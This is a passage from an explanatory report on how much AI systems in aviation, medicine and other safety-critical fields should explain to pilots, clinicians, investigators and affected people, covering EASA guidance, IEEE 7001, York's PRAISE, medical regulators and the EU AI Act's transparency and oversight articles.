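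EASA lists an assistant that proposes a diversion as an example of Level 1B but doesn't work out the assistant's explanations in detail. The following example, with invented figures and screen messages, shows how the objectives could apply to the airliner flying from Geneva to London.

Explanation begins in training, where pilots learn how a system works so that they can later interpret its behaviour without an explanation on the screen. EASA calls this latent explainability. Training on the assistant would cover how it ranks airports, what it leaves out (for example, its stopping distances assume both engines are working), and the airline's own settings, such as a preference for airports where it has staff. Pilots of the 737 MAX had no comparable training on MCAS.

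Teaching this beforehand lets the designer shorten the cockpit display. A pilot who knows that the fuel figure always excludes the final reserve doesn't need a note about it on every flight. But she has to remember the fact, possibly years later and under stress, so the designer should also display anything that could cause an accident if forgotten. If an update changes how the assistant calculates fuel, the old training can cause errors.

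Suppose London closes about an hour before landing, while the flight is in calm cruise. The crew have time to compare options, so the assistant can show three airports with the weather at each, the source and time of each report, and the expected fuel on landing. It can also explain its trade-off, for example that Paris would save fuel but Brussels would make it easier for the airline to get passengers to London. The crew should know when a recommendation includes a commercial preference, because they may not share it.

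If instead an engine fails during the climb, the same assistant should show far less. Three short lines might be enough:

- Proposed: Paris Charles de Gaulle.
- Geneva rejected: crosswind 34 knots, limit 30.
- Stopping distances do not allow for the failed engine.

The crew can quickly check the second line and allow for the third. They can ask for more detail at any point (EXP-16), but are more likely to once the aircraft is under control. They might then ask why Lyon ranked lower, or look through the full ranking after landing.

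EASA says that users may not benefit from a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation, and that the explanation can come afterwards. This works for a system that acts by itself. The crew can learn on the ground why it made a routine adjustment during a difficult approach. But the diversion assistant only makes proposals, and a reason given after landing is too late to help the crew decide whether to reject one. At Level 1B, an urgent proposal should therefore come with a short reason.

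If a system's action will affect the flight, the crew should know beforehand (EXP-15). EASA's example is a system that can lower the landing gear, which changes how the aircraft performs. Advance notice also helps avoid startling the crew.

The assistant should also monitor whether its inputs fall within the conditions it was designed for (EXP-05) and warn the crew about unsafe operating conditions in time for them to respond (EXP-19). EASA wants this monitoring to cover the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. A strong tailwind, a wet runway and a heavy aircraft might each be within the limits, yet the developer's data might contain hardly any landings that combined all three. A warning about this combination would serve the same purpose as the red message in the apartment experiments.

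A warning such as "outside design conditions" is of little use if the crew don't know how to respond, so their training and instructions should include procedures for it (EXP-18). For the diversion assistant, the procedure might be to ignore the ranking and compare airports by hand. This is slow, so crews would need to practise a faster version for emergencies.

### What engineers and investigators receive

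The engineers, by contrast, need to see before approval how the ranking changes as crosswind increases, for many airports and types of failure, and whether the proposals are worse in regions with little data. EASA's examples of suitable methods include heat maps and pictures that strongly activate parts of a network. These methods apply to image recognition and would help little with airport data. EASA describes these examples as illustrative and expects better techniques to emerge.

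After approval, engineers get much of their information from recordings. Developers should provide a way to record and later retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user (EXP-09). Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue for as long as the system runs. A separate recorder can store the data, and EASA often prefers this.

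EASA distinguishes three uses of these recordings. The airline uses them to monitor safety in its own operations. It might find that crews reject the assistant's first choice unusually often at one airport. The developer uses them to look for departures from the expected behaviour and for drift, where the inputs in service no longer resemble the ones the developer planned for. A new airport or a change in the format of weather reports could cause drift. Investigators use the recordings to reconstruct an accident or serious incident.

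The data recorded for investigators should show the system's inputs and outputs in order, along with any breakdown in communication between the system and the crew. This may require recordings of the pilots' voices or images of their actions at the controls. On an aircraft, the memory should survive a crash and keep its data for a long time without power, and investigators should be able to find it in the wreckage. They also need tools to convert the data into a readable form.

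Suppose the airliner runs off the end of the runway in Paris. The assistant may have used an old wind report, or it may have had the right data but ranked Paris too highly. It may also have put the warning about stopping distances on a page that the crew never opened. These failures need different remedies, and investigators can tell them apart only if someone recorded the data, the ranking and what the screen showed.

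The recorder doesn't have to store a full explanation of every proposal. Issue 2 covers only models that stay fixed after approval, so engineers can usually rerun the same version on the recorded inputs and examine it for as long as they like. But the developer has to keep every version that has flown. If the assistant produces its explanations with a language model, the recorder should also store the exact words, because a second run might produce different wording.

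EASA limits this use of recordings to official safety investigations, which aim to prevent accidents rather than establish who was responsible. EXP-09 therefore doesn't entitle insurers or courts to the data.

### No limit on detail

EXP-13 and its guidance set no maximum number of items, reading time or workload score. One developer could give the crew of the stricken airliner three lines of explanation and another could give thirty, and both could say they had considered the task, the situation and the user's expertise.

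A single limit on the amount of information would be hard to justify, because experiments show that the effects of overload depend on the kind of information and on what else the person is doing. Thirty numbers in a clear chart might be easier to use than ten in a paragraph. But certifiers still have to approve or reject particular screens, and EASA gives them little help in deciding how much information is too much.

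Developers can use the relevance objective to decide how much to explain. If an explanation is meant to help the pilot assess the AI's proposal, the developer can test different versions of the display in a simulated engine failure, with some bad proposals included, and show the certifier which version leads to the best decisions in the time available.

Such a test works better for comparing displays than for proving that one is safe. Even if all 30 crews in a test reject an unsuitable airport, up to about 10% of crews could still accept it in practice, by the 3/n rule for rare failures. Pilots in a simulator also expect trouble, and may read the screen more carefully than they would on an ordinary flight.

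### Less explanation for trusted systems

EXP-13 also lets developers take trust into account. EASA reasons that users who trust a system may accept a less detailed explanation, while those with little trust may ask for more detail before they accept a decision. This is plausible as a description of how people behave, but risky as a design rule, because people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it, and those people most need help noticing its errors.

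Pilots often come to trust an assistant on routine flights, but its dangerous errors may occur on rare ones. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 proposals, 980 on routine flights and 20 after engine failures, and gets five wrong in each group. It is right 99% of the time overall but only 75% of the time after an engine failure. A pilot who has used it for years has good reason to trust it, but a designer who shortened explanations because of that trust would shorten them even after an engine failure, when the pilot should check the proposal.

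EASA's approach spares pilots a long explanation on every flight, which they would learn to ignore, and still lets them request more. But a pilot who trusts a bad proposal has no reason to ask. A safer rule would set the amount of detail by how reliable the system has proved in the situation at hand. The assistant could then give little detail about a routine change of destination and more after an engine failure, however much the crew liked the assistant.

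EASA recognises elsewhere that trust and reliability can differ. It notes that an explanation that warns of a malfunction won't increase trust, so a designer who aimed only to build trust would leave such warnings out. The right to customise explanations could also cause users to miss warnings, because a pilot who chooses the shortest setting on a quiet flight may forget to change it back. Users should therefore not be able to switch off warnings of unsafe conditions.

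### How to show that an explanation is valid

Developers should also ensure that each explanation is valid (EXP-17). EASA covers this in one sentence and doesn't suggest a method of compliance or specify what counts as valid.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes one attempt to meet the objective for AI agents that direct simulated aircraft in a digital twin, a detailed computer model of UK airspace. Controllers learn in basic training to plan ahead, so the agents have to show their plans as well. The digital twin can present these plans as flight strips, the short records controllers use to track each aircraft. Radar data and the agents' instructions go into a log for later review, as EXP-09 requires. For validity, the framework relies on people to assess the agents' planning much as they would a trainee's.

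The familiar format should save controllers effort, and an experienced assessor can spot a bad plan. But a plan can look sensible without having guided what the agent did. Developers could test for this by comparing the displayed plan with the agent's later instructions. If the strip shows an aircraft descending in five minutes and the agent tells it to descend immediately, with no change in traffic, the strip wasn't a valid explanation. The diversion assistant would need a different test. If its output gives crosswind as the reason for rejecting Geneva, engineers can lower only the crosswind in the data and see whether Geneva rises in the ranking.

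### Changes since 2024

EASA has begun to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it responded to the EU AI Act by publishing NPA 2025-07, a proposed set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA will base this work on Issue 2, according to the terms of reference. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and encourages "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

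Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal, which had not come out by then, will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that operational explainability is key to the proposed framework because operators must understand a system's limits and be able to intervene safely. Organisations would also have to keep traceable records for oversight and investigations. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Read strictly, that would exclude many neural networks. EASA would allow them within limits if developers can provide enough other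 evidence.

*ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), a joint paper by ECA and the international pilots' federation, also lists "calibrated trust" among its priorities for regulation. This means trust that rises and falls with the system's reliability, and it would correct the weakness in EXP-13. EASA seems to be moving in the same direction. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, shows over-reliance moving from the ethics assessment to the human-factors guidance, where display designers are more likely to address it. The part of the ethics assessment on interaction with AI moves to explainability.

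In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge). The announcement (EASA, 2026) describes this wider scope but lists no changes to individual explainability objectives, whose wording and numbering may still differ from those in Issue 2.

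*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of the proposed issue, reports that EASA keeps the division between operational and development explainability. It also describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts her, so the alert has to contain most of the explanation. In delegated oversight, a separate system does the monitoring in place of a person, and it needs data it can check rather than a readable account. Engineers and investigators would still need a readable account of both systems.

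In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) acknowledges that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For the diversion assistant, it is therefore better to ask whether a crew with a failed engine could notice a bad proposal than whether they trust the assistant.

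FOR-DEC AI is a cockpit system that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. It was one of ten finalists, chosen from 50 submissions, in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September 2026. Ryan reports that the system's maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, intends crews to be able to trace its reasoning and says that the pilot remains the decision-maker.

Systems with more authority may be much further off. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or any Level 3B system before 2050. If so, the rules that matter most to pilots for the next decade will be those for Level 1B, where the crew have to judge every proposal themselves.

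## How do other standards match transparency to each audience?

EASA leaves developers to decide how much detail each person needs. Designers in other fields can get help with that decision from several sources. The engineering association IEEE has a standard with numbered levels of transparency, and the University of York publishes step-by-step guidance. A group of French researchers proposes comparing the benefits of an explanation with its costs, and medical regulators have listed what people should know about a device.

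### Numbered levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021 covers autonomous systems of every kind, from care robots to diagnostic software. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft version. It distinguishes five audiences: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each audience it sets levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 (the most that designers can achieve). Each level names a feature, and an assessor simply checks whether the system has it. In abbreviated form, the levels for robots include:

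| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also covers high-level decisions |
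| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined in the draft | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) describes a fifth level for users as well, a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation.

The lowest levels require very little, but some of the systems in earlier cases would have had trouble meeting them. Boeing left MCAS out of the 737 MAX manuals, so pilots did not have even the level 1 description of how the system would behave. Cruise's cars did record their surroundings, as level 1 for investigators requires, and the footage showed the dragging that the company left out of its written report.

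When Winfield and colleagues wrote, levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now answer either question fluently, though not necessarily faithfully. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information, so an invented reason should not count. But an assessor who checks only that the robot answers could easily accept one.

Winfield and colleagues demonstrate an assessment on RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear that connects to the internet, talks to children and recognises faces through cameras in its eyes. An earlier risk assessment had found that someone might trip over it, that its batteries might overheat, and that a child might come to believe the toy cared for them. The toy also kept no log, which would have made it almost impossible to investigate an accident. The transparency assessment assumes that the manufacturer has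 since added one. The results are:

- **Users, levels 1 and 2:** parents get a manual that covers risks such as addiction and over-trust, and the family gets an interactive online guide.
- **The public, level 1:** the toy announces that it is a robot when it wakes up.
- **Certifiers, level 2:** the toy meets a European safety standard, and the manufacturer can show how it validated the design.
- **Investigators, level 2:** the toy logs its sensor readings, commands and movements.
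- **Lawyers, level 2:** the manufacturer can hand over its ethical risk assessment.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one audience. RoboTED would have complied with only its manual and no log. Winfield and colleagues therefore say it would be misleading to call a system compliant without giving its level for each audience.

RoboTED would score higher if it could answer questions about its behaviour, but some answers might reveal private information about the child. Higher levels can also be unnecessary. In a second fictional example, a company planning a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals decides against levels 3 and 4 for users because the robot does only a few things and signals them with lights and sounds. It also decides not to log the reasons for the robot's decisions, because the robot behaves simply and doesn't learn. For lawyers, however, the company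 aims for level 4, with complete records of its quality checks and ethical reviews.

Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can make users over-confident, and that secrecy is often a system's first line of defence against attackers. They also report a debate over whether a system should interpret its own log, since doing so could add errors or bias. They recommend using an ethical risk assessment to choose the levels, and expect safety-critical systems generally to need higher ones. The levels don't limit the length of an answer. A diversion assistant that replied to "why?" with ten pages would have the level 3 feature, but a pilot with a failed engine could not use the answer.

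### The York guidance

The University of York's guidance has no levels. Ward, in *Interpretability techniques*, asks how interpretable a model must be to provide assurance. The designer answers this by deciding who needs to understand the system, what they need to understand, what type of explanation would suit them, and when they need it. The purpose also matters, because finding out why a system caused harm may require different information from predicting and preventing harm.

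The designer then writes specific requirements, decides which types of interpretability would meet them, and weighs the trade-offs of each possible model. Sometimes the best choice is a model simple enough to follow directly. Otherwise, the designer selects post-hoc methods and presents their results in a format that suits the audience. Finally, the designer evaluates whether the explanations suit that audience and are faithful to the model.

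A hospital could apply these steps to a sepsis model like Epic's. It might require that nurses can tell whether an alert reflects the patient's condition or only the tests doctors have already ordered. This calls for a local explanation, which an additive model could provide. The screen might then show that most of the score comes from a blood culture ordered at 10:40. Engineers could test whether this explanation is faithful by deleting the order from the record and seeing whether the score falls by as much as the screen implies. They could test whether it suits nurses by checking whether nurses respond differently to this alert than to one based on falling blood pressure.

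Ward says that developers mainly need global explanations and end users need local ones. This is a reasonable starting point, but Sarah Meredith needed to know a global fact, the liver score's five-year limit. Pilots also need some general knowledge of how a system behaves, and EASA expects them to learn this in training.

Ward's advice on timing is more helpful. During development, interpreting a model can reveal gaps in its data. Once the model is in operation, he says, people need explanations in cases where it is known to perform poorly, so that they can challenge the result. A designer who followed this advice would give more detail where the system is less reliable, regardless of what users think of it.

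### Disclosure as a means to other ends

York researchers have also proposed a way to argue that the use of a system is ethically acceptable as well as safe. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, call it PRAISE. It is a template for an argument much like a safety case, and its main claim is that nobody affected by the system could reasonably reject the decision to use it. Four principles support this claim:

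- **Justice:** the distribution of benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy is fair.
- **Beneficence:** the people affected benefit from the system.
- **Non-maleficence:** the system causes no unjustified harm.
- **Respect for human autonomy:** people can still live and act according to their own reasons.

In PRAISE, transparency matters only when and because it helps achieve the other four principles. A designer should therefore be able to say how each piece of information helps someone judge the system or act on one of these principles, but doesn't need to reveal as much as possible.

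Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robo-taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station. If bad weather is degrading a taxi's sensors, a remote operator needs to know that the taxi will soon have to hand over control or make an emergency stop. Telling her supports human autonomy, because she can't take over safely without that information. If the taxis keep failing to yield properly to human operators in certain places, an investigator might need to know why the developers changed the training data, though the operator doesn't. PRAISE covers information about both how the machine works and what its developers decided.

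Porter and colleagues judge the quality of this information by four rules of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice. Speakers should give the right amount of information, tell the truth, be relevant and communicate clearly. Giving too much information can therefore be as much of a failure as giving too little. They add that too much can even distract people from a developer's bad intentions.

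A developer could abuse this approach by claiming that an embarrassing fact doesn't serve any of the four principles. But people can't raise a reasonable objection to a risk they haven't been told about, so PRAISE should require disclosure of at least the facts that might lead them to object. PRAISE also asks developers to set out the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy for each affected group, and no group should bear only risks.

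Porter and colleagues leave open how to establish the "right amount" of information and whether it should increase with risk. They planned to address these questions by applying PRAISE to real systems. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) reports on its web page *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* that researchers have since evaluated PRAISE with the company Ufonia, using Dora, an AI tool that holds clinical conversations.

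### Weighing benefits against costs

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, offer a more explicit rule for deciding how much to explain. The designer begins with the context, which includes the audience's expertise and available time, the harm the system could cause, the regulations that apply, and any practical need for explanations, such as certification. The next step is to survey the technical tools. The designer then chooses the global and local explanations with the greatest net benefit:

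net benefit = total benefit to society − total cost to society

Many of these benefits and costs are hard to measure, so Beaudouin and colleagues suggest rating them low, medium or high. They identify seven kinds of cost:

| Cost | Example |
|---|---|
| Designing the explanation | No single method suits every application, so each may need its own |
| Less accurate predictions | A bank may choose a weaker model for detecting money laundering because it can explain it |
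| Creating and storing logs | A self-driving car produces so much data that its recorder might hold only the last three hours |
| Revealing trade secrets | Competitors could copy a company's methods, and small companies may suffer most |
| Conflict with security and other policies | Criminals could learn how to evade a fraud detector |
| Less freedom in future decisions | An organisation that gives a reason once may have to apply the same rule to later cases |
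| Slower innovation | Adding explanations may delay a product's release |

Interpretable models often perform almost as well as opaque ones, at least on tabular data, so choosing one may reduce performance less than designers expect. Designers should measure the difference in their own system instead of assuming it is large.

Logs can also compromise people's privacy. An airport gate that recognises faces generally shouldn't store personal data, including the reason a traveller's face failed to match the passport. This protects the traveller, but she can't find out why the gate refused her, and it's difficult to test whether the gate makes more mistakes with some skin colours than with others.

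Beaudouin and colleagues recognise that the detail an auditor needs could overwhelm someone using the system to make a decision, but they don't include overload among their seven costs. They should, because overload affects the person who has to act. A designer who considered only those seven costs might give a pilot a long explanation because it is cheap to produce. For a safety-critical display, the extra errors caused by overload could easily outweigh the cost of designing a shorter explanation.

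Beaudouin and colleagues generally expect greater potential harm to justify more explanation. This rule works better if the additional explanation goes to certifiers and investigators, because an engine failure greatly increases the potential harm while leaving the pilot less time to read. Their example of a partly automated car that fails to slow down for a cyclist supports this division. Investigators need a detailed record of the car's decisions, while the driver only needs to be told that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist and that she has to intervene.

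Even this message may be impossible to provide, because a car that hasn't recognised a cyclist may have detected nothing to report. Showing the driver which road users the car has detected would be more realistic, since she could then notice when one is missing. This would also need testing, because she would have to divide her attention between the display and the road.

Beaudouin and colleagues also suggest that an expert radiologist may need less explanation because she can recognise when a tool is likely to go wrong. But in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists, so this assumption is risky.

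The result of the comparison may depend on who makes it. A company has a reason to exaggerate the harm of revealing its trade secrets and understate the benefit to an injured customer. Beaudouin and colleagues propose that the operator present its risk assessment to an independent body, which would challenge it and could improve it.

### What clinicians and patients should learn, and when

The transparency principles that the MHRA published with its American and Canadian counterparts in 2024 describe more concretely what people should know about a medical device. They recommend explaining what the device is for, which patients it suits, and how it fits into the clinician's work, including whether it should inform or replace her judgement. Clinicians should also know how well it performs, how it can fail, how uncertain its results are, and which groups of patients its data represent poorly.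 The regulators recommend explaining how the device reaches its results when this information is available and easy to understand.

When to disclose information depends on the decision it supports. A hospital may need detailed information before it buys or starts using a device. Staff may then need prompt notice of updates and newly discovered problems. During care, a short on-screen warning may be appropriate at a high-risk step or when the device receives an unusual input. For instance, if the training data included few children, the hospital's purchasing team could review the details before buying, and a clinician could get a warning only when she enters a child's record.

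The intended audience includes patients, both as users of devices and as people who receive care with them. In their non-binding principles, the regulators suggest plain language in some cases and technical language for specialists, but they don't specify which facts to give patients. A manufacturer could therefore follow much of this advice in a document for clinicians and still leave someone in Meredith's position unaware that an algorithm had affected her care.

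In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance with more detailed advice for manufacturers. The FDA recommends asking what else users might be doing when they need the information, how soon they have to act on it, and whether the people who interpret the results also operate the device. It warns that additional information can reduce understanding. It says explanation tools can help, but they could also "significantly mislead users" if manufacturers don't design and test them properly for the people who will use them. The evidence on heat maps supports this warning.

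The draft also says that telling people about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. If a device often misses a disease in older women, a warning alerts the clinician but doesn't help her find the cases the device misses. The manufacturer may have to improve the model or restrict its use. Boeing's response to the Lion Air crash had a similar weakness, because the company told airlines about MCAS but the aircraft kept flying with the same design.

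The guidance is still a draft. On 1 October 2026, the agency made finalising it a top priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It also plans to draft advice on generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, and how to evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

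### Are the standards specific enough?

Winikoff and colleagues argue that existing standards are too general to specify what a system should be able to explain. For example, the checklist for trustworthy AI from the European Commission's expert group has only two questions about explanation: whether developers explained the system's decisions to users, and whether they keep surveying users to see if they understand.

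They make a similar criticism of IEEE 7001's example of a medical diagnosis system. The example calls for interactive information on how the system works and for answers to "why?" and "what if?" questions. But it doesn't address how anyone would know that an explanation gives the real reason, or whether the explanation includes the system's confidence. It also leaves out "why not?" questions, although explanations that answer them helped Omeiza's participants most.

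Their alternative is a one-page scoresheet. It records whether outsiders can examine the source code and training data, what information is available on how the system works and how well it performs, and which kinds of questions the system can answer about a single decision. It also records whether explanations are generated automatically or compiled by hand. The assessor rates the reliability of the explanations as low or high and notes what the developers did to ensure it.

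One way to check reliability is to compare two situations in which the system behaves differently. Suppose the diversion assistant proposes Paris in one case and Geneva in another, and the only difference between the cases is the crosswind at Geneva. If the assistant explains its choice of Paris only in terms of fuel, which was the same in both cases, it has left out the factor that changed its decision.

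Winikoff and colleagues applied the scoresheet to six systems, two of which differed in a way that a single overall score would have hidden. ChatGPT, which they used to recommend travel activities, answered many kinds of question about its suggestions, but there was no information on whether its stated reasons were the real ones. A service robot's logs contained reliable reasons for its actions, but developers had to turn them into explanations by hand.

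The scoresheet doesn't show how much explanation is enough. Before filling it in, assessors have to identify the people involved, their goals and how much risk they would accept. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) likewise says designers have no detailed, easily reusable definition of an explainable autonomous system, and recommends working out the requirements with representatives of everyone involved. This takes time, but it can reveal needs that designers would miss. For example, the pilots in Zhang's study wanted to know whether a fuel figure included the final reserve, a detail that a general standard would be unlikely to mention.

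ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in September 2025, describes methods for meeting the explainability objectives of different groups, including industry and policy makers (ISO, 2025).

### Where the approaches agree and conflict

All these approaches start from the audience's needs, and none recommends giving everyone as much information as possible. They also broadly agree that an explanation has to be truthful. IEEE 7001 includes honesty in its definition of transparency, Ward asks designers to evaluate faithfulness, and the FDA asks manufacturers to test their explanation tools.

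The standards disagree more about how to decide the final amount of transparency. An outside assessor can check a numbered level fairly easily, but the feature that level requires may not help its users much. An explanation designed for a particular task is more likely to help them, but it is harder for an outsider to tell whether the designer chose well. For a safety-critical system, it makes sense to set fixed requirements for recordings and manuals, and to test displays with the people who will use them.

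PRAISE and the cost-benefit approach can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a hospital tool works poorly for 200 patients with a rare condition, and a separate explanation for them would be expensive. A cost-benefit comparison might favour leaving it out because so few people would gain. Under PRAISE, those 200 patients could reasonably object to bearing a risk nobody had explained to them. Beaudouin and colleagues include individual rights among the benefits of explanation, but the costs can still outweigh those rights.

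The approaches also differ on recordings. IEEE 7001 requires a recorder for investigators, while Winikoff and colleagues leave recorders out of their scoresheet because a system can explain itself without a recorder. Beaudouin and colleagues treat logs as useful but costly. The argument for a recorder is strong in aircraft and driverless cars, because investigators can't repeat the accident and the company may not give them an honest account.

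There is little evidence on whether any of these approaches makes systems safer. Winfield and colleagues used fictional robots, and Porter and colleagues used an imaginary taxi service. Winikoff and colleagues assessed existing systems, but nobody else had used their scoresheet at that point, and they did not measure whether it helped people catch errors. According to the FDA's draft, transparency information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device, but that would be a benefit only if the device were good enough to justify using it.

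To test one of these approaches directly, researchers could give several design teams the same AI system, have some of the teams follow the approach, and compare how well clinicians or pilots catch planted errors with each team's display. The test would need many teams, because with only two, the better result might be due to more talented designers rather than the guidance.

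## What does the law require people to be told?

Unlike the voluntary guidance from IEEE, York and the medical regulators, the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is binding. Most of its duties apply only to systems it classes as "high-risk". These duties fall mainly on the provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital).

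### What the provider must tell the hospital

The European Commission's *Article 13*, a page in its online edition of the Act, sets out what providers must tell deployers. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must come with "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions that state its purpose, its accuracy in tests, and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger someone. When appropriate, the instructions must also cover its performance for particular groups of people and the data it learned from. The ventilator model's developers, for example, would probably have to disclose that they left out patients whose breathing tubes had to be put back in.

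Article 13 doesn't require an interpretable model or an explanation of every result. The instructions must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". *Recital 72* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's introductory statement of reasons, goes further, stating that deployers should be able to understand how the system works, but recitals don't create duties by themselves. An opaque sepsis model could probably comply if the hospital knew what its score meant, how accurate it was and when not to rely on it. This is closer to London's view, that proven accuracy can justify an opaque tool, than to Rudin's.

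### What the supervisor must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers the people who oversee an AI system while it is running. The provider must supply the system so that they can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Stopping must leave the system in a safe state. For software that controls a ventilator, this presumably means handing control to staff while the machine keeps the patient breathing.

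Supervisors must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. This is a weak safeguard, because people can know about the bias and still accept a wrong answer. A general warning in a training course doesn't point to the odd fact in a particular case, whereas the red message in the apartment experiments did. But Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably ask for proof that they can, such as a test with planted errors.

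The Act is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Article 14 does not require an equivalent check for a medical diagnosis.

Providers and deployers once had to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since an amendment in July 2026, they only have to support the development of that knowledge, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

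### What the affected person can ask

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives rights to the people a decision affects. Suppose an AI tool ranks emergency patients by urgency, and a woman with chest pain waits four hours because it ranked her low. She could ask the hospital for a clear and meaningful explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The hospital might tell her that the tool proposed a low priority, that a nurse accepted it, and that her normal pulse was the main reason.

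She has this right only if the decision has legal effects or affects her to a similar degree, and if she believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can make exceptions, and Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. The right does not entitle her to the model's code or to a comparison of its error rates for women and men.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expresses doubt that Article 86 will have much effect, partly because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already contains a similar right. But the GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article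 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI's output. This difference matters in hospitals, where a clinician usually makes the final decision.

### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

Article 86 applies only to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency triage, credit scoring and recruitment. Annex III also lists safety components used in road traffic management, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but Article 86 excludes them, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes.

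A system can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside assessment under certain EU product laws. The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A car's pedestrian detector qualifies, but software that only remembers the driver's seat position does not.

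For medical devices, the Act's own duties apply. For cars and machinery, it leaves the detailed requirements to the laws for those products. In aviation, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components. The amendment also postponed the main duties, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. As of December 2026, the position is:

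| System | When the duties in Articles 13 and 14 apply | Right to an explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage tool | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Safety component of a power grid or road traffic system | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Medical device with high-risk AI | 2 August 2028 | Only if its use is also in Annex III |
| Machinery with high-risk AI | Through machinery rules, by 2 August 2028 | No |
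| AI safety component of a car or an aircraft | Through future rules for each sector, with no fixed date | No |

Article 86 therefore gives the right to an explanation to people refused a loan but not to most people injured by a safety-critical product. A passenger on the diverted flight to Paris doesn't have this right, and neither does a pedestrian hit by a driverless car. A patient whose breathing tube was removed too early on the ventilator model's recommendation probably doesn't either.

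The Act's duties for medical devices may also shrink. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act does, so that it can limit the Act's overlapping requirements, which could include Articles 13 and 14.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the parts of the Act that were not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is among them. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), an Austrian government manual, gave the same date before the amendment. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a hospital could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before then.

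A provider that puts a model of medical device on the market before August 2028 can generally keep selling new units without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A private clinic could therefore buy one in 2029 without getting the information Article 13 requires. But older systems intended for use by public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

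### The woman who was refused a phone contract

The most detailed ruling on what counts as an adequate explanation is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. It concerned credit scoring under the GDPR, rather than safety or the AI Act. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it.

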